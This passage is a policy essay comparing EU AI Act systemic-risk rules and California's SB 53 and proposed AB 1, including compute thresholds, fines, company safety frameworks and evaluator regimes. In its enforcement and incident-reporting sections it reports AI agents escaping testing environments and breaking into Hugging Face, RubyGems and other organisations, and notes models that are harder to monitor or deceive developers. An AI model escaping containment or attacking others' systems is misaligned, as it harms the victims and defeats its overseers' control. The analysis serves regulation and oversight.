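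Suppose a popular model gives dangerous medical advice in a language with 2,000 speakers, and withdrawing it would disrupt thousands of businesses. A law built around individual rights would give those speakers a claim to have the fault corrected. Under the Act's definition of systemic risk, they are probably too few to count, and the disruption would be a reason not to withdraw the model. Mei and Sag's description of this part of the Act therefore seems more accurate than Bradford's, though other European laws, such as those on product liability, might still help these speakers.

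But managing risk and protecting rights are often the same activity. British inspectors do both when they enforce the Health and Safety Executive's upper limits on the risk of death. Testing whether a model would help someone start a pandemic also manages a risk and protects the rights of everyone who might catch the disease.

Mei and Sag's argument is also mainly about the purpose of European regulation, while the mirroring requirement concerns whether a law is justified. A legislature can pass a good law for poor reasons. There would be little reason to make developers test AI models for catastrophic dangers if the models could not seriously hurt anyone, but nearly all of the reason would remain if European institutions were already perfectly stable. The case for the systemic-risk rules therefore depends on people's claim not to be endangered, so the rules satisfy the grounding version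 even if officials in Brussels care more about order.

### The compute presumption

The Commission needs a way to tell which models might pose systemic risk, preferably before anyone releases them. The Act uses the amount of calculation that went into training. A floating-point operation is one calculation with decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the threshold is 10²⁵ of them. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just cross the line:

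> 6 × 100,000,000,000 × 17,000,000,000,000 = 1.02 × 10²⁵

According to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that any model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", a term for models at least as capable as the leading ones. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

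No moral norm concerns the number of multiplications a computer performs. The compute threshold is therefore further from morality than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the public's risk of death. HSE's limit is set on the danger itself, so a plant just over it is always more dangerous to its neighbours than a plant just under it. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a model just over the threshold can be less dangerous than one just under it.

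One hypothetical model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, mostly on old novels and parliamentary debates in forty languages. It translates very well but cannot write working code or pass a first-year biology exam. A second hypothetical model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the Act's threshold. Its developer trained it on a stronger model's answers and then on virology papers, and it gives better advice on modifying viruses than any other model. The Act's presumption of systemic risk applies to the first model but not the second.

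The Act does not ban the translator but requires its developer to investigate and report. The moral norm behind that requirement is the duty of reasonable assurance, which also supported licensing for drug makers. If the norm were instead "do not release a dangerous model", the threshold would be over-inclusive, like the full ban on the cheap drug process. A developer starting a training run of this size cannot be sure what the finished model will be able to do, but it does know roughly how much computing it has paid for. The duty of assurance is vague about how much reason for suspicion triggers it, and the 10²⁵ threshold makes the trigger definite. The threshold is therefore better described as specification when a developer does not yet know what it has built.

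Once the translator exists and has shown no dangerous ability in any test, its developer has given most of the assurance it owed, so continuing to hold the developer to the full set of duties would be over-inclusive. The right of rebuttal deals with this case, much as Simester's licensing scheme would release competent drug makers from the ban. The Commission decides whether a rebuttal succeeds, so a developer who wrongly thinks its model is safe cannot exempt itself, as it could under a defence of safe use.

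The Commission can make mistakes too. Suppose 50 models are above the threshold, of which 40 are risky, and 200 are below it, of which five are risky. The Commission exempts eight of the ten harmless models above the threshold, but also one risky model. It finds and designates only three of the five risky models below the threshold.

| Rule | Risky models covered | Harmless models covered | Risky models missed |
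|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Threshold with a right of rebuttal | 39 | 2 | 6 |
| Threshold with rebuttal and designation | 42 | 2 | 3 |

If the extra duties cost €10 million per model, rebuttal saves nine developers €90 million. At €2 million for each death prevented, the figure used in the measles example, that is equivalent to preventing 45 deaths. Suppose the risky model that escaped the extra duties could cause an attack killing a million people. If the duties would have cut the chance of that attack by more than about 1 in 22,000, the expected loss of life from exempting the model outweighs the savings. This is a good reason for the Act to treat exemptions as exceptional and to put the burden of argument on the developer.

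Allowing rebuttal does not address the model that excels only in virology. Its developer would have to notify the Commission if the model matched the most advanced models overall, but it does not. Unless the Commission learns of the model, the developer is constrained only by its moral duty.

The threshold will also become less accurate as the technology changes. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, so more of these models fall below the threshold. The most advanced models use far more than 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold also covers models that are no longer close to the frontier. The Commission may amend it, but raising it would miss more of the dangerous models, and lowering it would cover even more models that are far from the frontier.

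The definition of high-impact capabilities creates another difficulty because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent in 2025 can still do so after better models appear, but its developer could then argue that it no longer meets the definition. Assessments of marginal risk have the same weakness when the baseline keeps rising.

### The duties and the fines

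Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties, and another article requires the notification. RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the wording on evaluation and mitigation. Nearly all of these duties resemble familiar moral duties.

| Legal duty | Closest moral duty without the law | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Give people at risk reasonable assurance | A recipient and a two-week deadline |
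| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Find out whether your work is dangerous | Standardised, up-to-date methods |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Do not endanger others | A focus on risks at Union level |
| Report serious incidents | Warn people you have endangered | A report to the regulator |
| Protect the model and its hardware | Keep dangerous things away from people who would misuse them | A focus on cybersecurity |

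Of these legal duties, the duty to report differs most from the corresponding moral duty. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the developer tells the hospital within the hour but never tells the Commission. The developer has warned the people it endangered but has still broken the law. The legal duty has a sound purpose, since a regulator can alert other hospitals and notice when several developers have the same problem. Those other hospitals also have a claim to a warning, and the developer may not know who they are.

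The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of a smaller company's turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, that share would be 30 per cent.

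As Stan notes, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, even if its model is harmless. The duty of assurance supports such a fine, because outsiders cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one if its developer will not answer questions. The argument from censure applies to a finding of negligence, because that finding condemns the company even though a fine is not a criminal conviction.

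### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

The requirement to "assess and mitigate" risks does not specify how much risk may remain. The Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to determine this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can show that they comply with the Act by following an approved code or by "alternative adequate means". OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code.

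The Code's safety and security chapter asks each developer to write a safety framework and apply it to its models in stages:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence.
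3. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four listed risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

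The developer has to explain why its tiers keep risk acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies test equally capable models by asking trained biologists and beginners to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Of 100 trained biologists, ten succeed without the model and 30 succeed with it. No beginner succeeds either way. The first company's framework requires strong safeguards once a model substantially helps trained biologists, while the second's requires them only once a model helps beginners. Both companies have measurable tiers and have followed their frameworks, but only the first must add safeguards before release.

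The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could easily object if the second company had no framework, ignored it or left out the safety margin. Objecting to the tier itself would be harder, because the Office has no legal limit to cite, whereas a British inspector can cite 1 in 10,000. The Office could argue that tripling the number of successful biologists is plainly too dangerous and that the company has therefore failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risk, but it would have to show that the company's choice falls outside the range a reasonable developer could defend. The Office can demand documents, test the model and require further safeguards. In serious cases the Commission can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

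Under the Act, a developer in talks with the Office may offer to take particular measures, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The company's own standard then becomes law for it, so it cannot quietly relax that standard when a competitor relaxes its own.

The Code's main requirement has a limited moral counterpart. Someone who decides that an activity is too dangerous to continue, and then continues it, does wrong whether or not a law forbids it. But this norm only requires people to act on their own judgement, so a company with reckless criteria can follow it perfectly. The duty not to endanger others also requires good criteria, and the Code leaves their quality mostly to the company's explanation and the Office's review.

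The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a separate part of the Code requires developers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Dividing these roles makes it harder for a product team to approve its own work, but it does not make the standard institutionally independent, because everyone involved may still work for the company that the standard binds.

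### Principles and specific rules

The EU chose to leave this much to developers, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons for and against doing so. A regulator can write a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Specific rules make it clearer to developers what they must do and are cheaper to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, whereas principles adapt better to new circumstances.

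Specific rules and principles also differ in who decides what counts as safe enough. Under a specific rule, a legislature or regulator decides beforehand and the developer complies. Under a principle, the developer decides first and the regulator reviews the decision. The Act's compute threshold is a specific rule and its duty to mitigate systemic risk is a principle, while the Code lies somewhere between the two.

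Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation start mainly with principles and become more rule-based over time. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply the principles, and that regulators urgently build up their expertise. They list several assumptions behind this advice, including that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The companies that know most about safety therefore have a motive to choose a lax standard, so the recommendation depends heavily on how good the oversight is.

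That oversight is still weak in places. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the Union to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. If the Office cannot check those claims, a company could choose a lax standard and report that it had met it, with little risk of being contradicted.

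The mirroring requirement is an awkward guide to this choice. Its strict version favours the principle, because "Do not expose people to unacceptable risk" has almost the same content as the moral norm behind it, while a rule requiring 500 test questions about virology has no moral counterpart. But an inspector can check whether a company used 500 questions, whereas the company can interpret "unacceptable" to suit itself. When the people bound by a legal norm also interpret it, a norm that copies morality word for word may protect the public less than one that does not.

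Regulators could move towards specific rules where experience supports them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, has suggested clarifying which safeguards the Office could require after an accident. One of his examples, reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), is restricting internet access until the developer solves the problem. That would turn part of the duty to mitigate into an instruction that a company could not easily reinterpret.

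### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By then it had obvious incidents to examine. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

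The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Soares, the Office asked about protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. She also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had breached its reporting duty by not filing a report about an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository.

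The Commission then took a sharper tone. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort. In October the Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the Union and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

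By 6 December the Commission had fined neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings will have to settle whether the Act covers models in testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation and sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of the main training run until the model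 is retired. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A company could answer that the article covers only the development of models that reach the market.

Hugging Face had the same moral complaint against OpenAI whether or not the model that broke in was for sale. Research is exempted for a good reason, since scientists need to study dangerous abilities and an experiment that stays in the laboratory endangers few outsiders. That reason no longer applies once an agent enters someone else's computers. If the exemption still applies at that point, it is over-inclusive.

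Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will have to show what adequate precautions would have been. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a company may have followed its own criteria when it decided to run a risky test, and the Commission would then have to argue that those criteria were too weak. Gori raises a similar issue about product liability, where a manufacturer may argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether regulators should accept that defense from an AI developer or examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

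## California's move from company-written to state-written AI safety standards

California's first law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety standards. European officials who think an AI company tolerates too much risk can cite a legal duty to mitigate it, but SB 53 contains no such duty. Just over a year later, after a series of accidents, the state's government recommended that California set the standards itself.

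These choices matter outside the state because California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 put their report into law. The California Assembly's analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

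### What SB 53 requires

The Act covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text would slightly exceed that limit. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves the heaviest duties for "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on training would not count as large if it and its affiliates had no revenue.

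The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or acting without meaningful supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes dangers from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

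This definition specifies how bad an accident must be but not how likely. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. It would cause four deaths a year on average, yet pose no catastrophic risk under the Act. Another model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 60 people would cause 0.006 deaths a year on average, but it would pose a catastrophic risk if a court considered that chance material.

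Every large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards it will then apply, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

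Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, that is 0.0025 per cent of revenue, whereas the European maximum is 3 per cent. Smaller developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading the public, but the Act sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

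### Fidelity to the company's own words

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model if more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get the model's help with a biological weapon succeed. In tests, 1 in 500 succeed, and the company releases the model anyway. It has violated its framework and may have to pay a penalty. A rival promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework and releases a model that helps in 1 in 10 attempts. Attempts to misuse the rival's model succeed 50 times as often, but the Attorney General would struggle to show that the rival had violated its framework. The first company could also have avoided the penalty by raising its limit to 1 in 100 before the release and publishing a reason.

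The closest moral counterpart to this part of SB 53 is a duty to be honest about one's commitments. A framework is like a baker's sign saying that her bread contains no nuts. She may change the recipe, but she must change the sign before anyone relies on it. A promise is more binding, because the person who made it cannot cancel it just by explaining why. The Act is a little looser than the baker's duty, since a company may have up to 30 days to publish its new framework, although the ban on misleading statements might cover some of that gap.

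So the central duty in SB 53 nearly satisfies even the strict version of the mirroring requirement. Companies already had a moral duty not to mislead people about serious dangers, and the Act mainly adds a format and a penalty. British limits on the risk of death and the European compute threshold match morality much less closely, but they do more to determine how safe an activity must be, which SB 53 leaves to each company.

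The legislature knew that honesty was not enough, and it declared in its findings that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is almost exactly the moral duty not to endanger others, but the legislature put it in the preamble and did not make it enforceable. The mirroring requirement allows a legislature to leave a moral duty unenforced in this way.

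Honesty protects people who can act on what they learn. A customer with a nut allergy can read the baker's sign and go elsewhere, but someone who might die in an engineered epidemic gains nothing by reading a developer's framework unless legislators, investors or employees also read it and act on it.

A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they have reasonable cause to report that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if the company has fully followed its framework. But the Attorney General who received such a report could not seek a penalty under the Act for the danger itself.

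### What the companies' frameworks contain

If the law enforces companies' own words, its effect depends on what they have written. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. The companies had all committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publishing one. The assessment used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

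Each framework received a score on each criterion, from 0 per cent if it did not mention the subject to 100 per cent if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the 12 companies' best provisions on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

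The scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, were especially low. Nearly all companies scored below 10 per cent, and Meta scored highest, at 22. Several described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, but none stated how probable such an outcome would have to be before they stopped. The table compares two of their definitions with SB 53 and with the British limit for major industrial sites.

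| Source | Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| Health and Safety Executive | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |

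Companies also scored close to zero on how they had set their tolerance. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had used outside guidance or public input, and whether they had justified any departures from industry norms. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent on outside guidance because it referred to research and to information shared through industry forums. No company documented how it set its tolerance, whereas British regulators did document how they set their limits.

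Some of the wording would let a company lower its standards without breaking its framework. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study let the company consider reducing its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI had a similar clause. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the study to score the new version.

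Companies have also dropped specific commitments. A draft of xAI's framework contained capability thresholds that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published the next month, omitted those thresholds. SB 53 would now require a large developer to justify a comparable change to a published framework. This is an improvement, although the Act does not require the justification to be good.

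The scores measure only what companies have committed to on paper, so a careful company with a short document may score worse than a careless one with a long document. A company could also set its danger threshold far too high and still earn marks for having one. SaferAI helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 per cent. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, whereas SaferAI gave them 20 and 21. But anyone can confirm, without relying on these judgements, that none of the 12 documents states a probability.

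### Evidence first, rules later

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best case for SB 53's design. AI changes so quickly that a legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and later legislation can draw on what they find.

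The history of the British limits supports this argument. Regulators could base their limit for workers on records of how many people died in different jobs. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI. SB 53 is a way to start collecting them, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents it has reviewed. Published frameworks also let companies copy one another's better ideas. Judging by SaferAI's figure of 54 per cent, this would probably help a great deal.

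The design is weaker at collecting evidence than its defenders hoped. Developers must report a loss of control, or a break-in to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer outside a test if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was physically hurt. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, writes in her summary of a new bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), that it is unclear whether that attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure.

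The Act also provides for little verification. It requires a company's framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but it does not authorise any official to test a model. Because the Act penalises broken commitments, lawyers have a reason to recommend vague ones. Stelling and colleagues think the penalties may help align practice with commitments, but note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

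Critics complained about the bargain from the start. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that the law had lost safety and liability provisions. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told legislators in October 2026 that the law might have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe", according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

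The Carnegie report does not treat SB 53 as final either. It recommends building California's capacity for evaluation and making sure the government hears about serious incidents. The dispute is therefore mostly about timing. In September 2025 a legislature could reasonably have thought that it knew too little to set a standard. A year later, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the governor's order cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. By then the law's supporters had some of the evidence they had wanted to wait for, though little of it came from the law.

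### From voluntary audits to a state baseline

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on checking AI systems. SB 813 creates government-approved verification organisations that developers may choose to hire. By May 2027 the state must announce its criteria for approving them. If someone later sues a developer that was audited, the audit is relevant to the developer's liability but does not settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence and reporting. As Moses points out, neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit.

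An audit also cannot supply a missing standard. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 distinguished minimum standards, which concerned compliance with California law, from advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded that minimum. For catastrophic risk, the minimum would have consisted largely of SB 53. An auditor could have confirmed that a company had published and followed a framework, but would have had no legal basis for calling the framework reckless.

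On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety standards, and they reported two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises their recommendations. The agencies say California should write minimum safety rules that bind every AI developer, instead of leaving each one to choose its own. Companies should undergo independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy a model. They should have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The agencies also recommend a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

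Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The main bill so far is AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. The legislature cannot advance the bill until it reconvenes in January. In *RTFB*, his reading of the bill's text, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement".

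| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
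| Outside checks | The company describes its own use of outside assessors | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The state may suspend a model's training, use or release |

The change from revenue to research spending would bring in a laboratory that spends $2 billion on training and sells nothing. The change from 50 casualties to one has attracted more attention, including in the headline of La (2026), *Is one death from AI too many?* The figure in AB 1 helps define which dangers a developer must investigate and manage. It does not forbid every model that might contribute to a death, a standard that would also rule out cars and electricity.

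On that reading, the lower figure is closer to the moral duty behind the law. People have a duty to each person not to endanger her, and her claim to protection is no weaker if 49 others aren't at risk with her. With the lower figure, the law would also cover the model with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 40 people. The argument for a high threshold is practical, since a state with few qualified evaluators may want them to focus on the worst dangers.

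Under AB 1, developers would also have to assess severe threats and address them before using a model internally or releasing it. This would require more than keeping their own promises, but "address" doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the state would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high" (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Someone will have to decide what level of risk is too high and defend that decision to companies that disagree.

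### What would justify the state's answer

Newsom objected that federal policy left "the fox to guard the henhouse". That is a reason to distrust standards that companies write for themselves. It doesn't show that the state's standards would be right, even though they would be institutionally independent in the sense used at the beginning.

In the earlier example of two models that could help build a weapon, safeguards that failed in one attempt in 1,000 led to one attack every thousand years on average. Suppose a developer's own framework allows no higher failure rate, but the state sets the limit at 1 in 100. The state's baseline would then allow an attack every hundred years on average. The developer could keep its stricter rule, but if it wanted to relax that rule, it could now cite an official document. The state could also be too strict and, to remove a trivial risk, delay a model that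 would speed up the search for new medicines.

A state baseline would specify the duty not to endanger people, as the British limits on the risk of death do, and it would satisfy the grounding version of the mirroring requirement for the same reason.

A common standard can answer a developer's objection to going first, which separate company standards cannot. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and none has good safeguards. If one spends $50 million on better ones, people planning an attack will use another model, and the company will lose money and perhaps customers for very little gain in safety. It can fairly ask why it should go first. A baseline that binds all five removes that objection, much as a law that makes ten households contribute to a doctor's salary removes the objection that the others will not pay. A developer may therefore owe the public more once its rivals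 have to do the same. The argument is weaker if attackers can turn to a sixth model from a developer that California cannot reach.

The state would need to do more than make the best existing practices compulsory. SB 53 already asks companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a state rule that copied those practices would still rest on choices the companies had made. SaferAI's results show that a company could adopt the best provision on every criterion and still never state how probable a catastrophe it was prepared to accept.

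Where morality permits a range of limits, the better reasons for preferring the state's choice to a company's concern how the state chooses. An agency can publish a proposed limit, explain the comparisons and estimates behind it, hear from the people at risk, and change the limit when the evidence changes. Voters can remove the officials responsible. This process does not make the limit correct, but it gives the people exposed to the risk a fairer justification than a company's private judgement would. That justification is least satisfactory for people outside California, who make up more than 99.5 per cent of those a global catastrophe would threaten.

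Evaluators can also find it hard to stay independent in a field with so few experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. An evaluator who may want a job at the company she inspects has a motive to be lenient, which is one reason for the state to publish its criteria instead of relying on her discretion. These moves are not evidence of bias, however, and the state needs people who understand the technology. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls.

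### Hadfield's case for process before substance

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the November recommendations, argues that governments should spend less effort on choosing safety rules and more on building institutions that can produce them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) identifies two deficits in current approaches. One is democratic, because companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable with little input from government. The other is technical, because there is not yet an established science for measuring a model's dangers or reliably reducing them. A state that corrected only the democratic deficit might set a limit on risk without any way to test whether models meet it.

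Her first remedy is a national register of frontier models. To deploy a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government confidentially the model's size, the data and computing used to build it, the tests the developer has run, and what the developer knows about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers have to check that a job applicant may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model.

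A duty to register a model has no moral counterpart of its own. Before the law existed, a developer with a well-tested model wronged nobody by not registering it. The duty resembles the American rule on reporting large cash payments, and both would fail the strict version of the mirroring requirement. The duty of reasonable assurance supports registration because outsiders cannot see what a company has built, and Hadfield argues that governments cannot regulate what is hidden from them.

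The proposal is very attractive partly because people can accept it while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Hadfield contrasts Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are sure that it threatens humanity's existence, with Yann LeCun, who considers such fears ridiculous. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A government could set up a register without first deciding who is right, and the register would help it decide. But the agreement would end when an official wanted to use the off-switch. Hadfield suggests suspension when risks are "significant enough", and the official would have to decide how much risk that is.

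Her second remedy, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, supplies part of that view. In a "regulatory market", the government states the outcome it wants, and licensed private regulators compete to work out technical requirements that achieve it. For example, the government might decide that a model must not increase terrorists' chances of developing a biological weapon more than existing non-AI tools do. Each private regulator would design its own tests, and each developer would choose a regulator and follow its rules. Elected officials would decide what is acceptable and leave the measurement to specialists.

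That example measures marginal risk against tools that do not use AI. It therefore avoids a weakness in many companies' assessments, which loosen whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. It is also very strict, since it appears to allow no increase in risk. A legislature could choose a less demanding outcome, but it would have to say so openly.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield proposes that the government license the regulators and require them to keep showing that their methods achieve the required outcome. This should work for self-driving cars, because cars under a lax regulator would soon have more accidents than other cars. It is less reassuring for engineered epidemics. If a strict regulator's methods allowed one attack in a thousand years and a lax regulator's allowed one in a hundred, there would probably be no attack in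 ten years under either. The government would then have to compare the regulators' tests and reasoning instead of their results.

California has so far borrowed only parts of this model. SB 813 provides for approved private verifiers but does not require developers to hire one. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to large developers. This would keep companies from choosing a lenient one, but it would also reduce the competition that Hadfield hopes will produce better tests.

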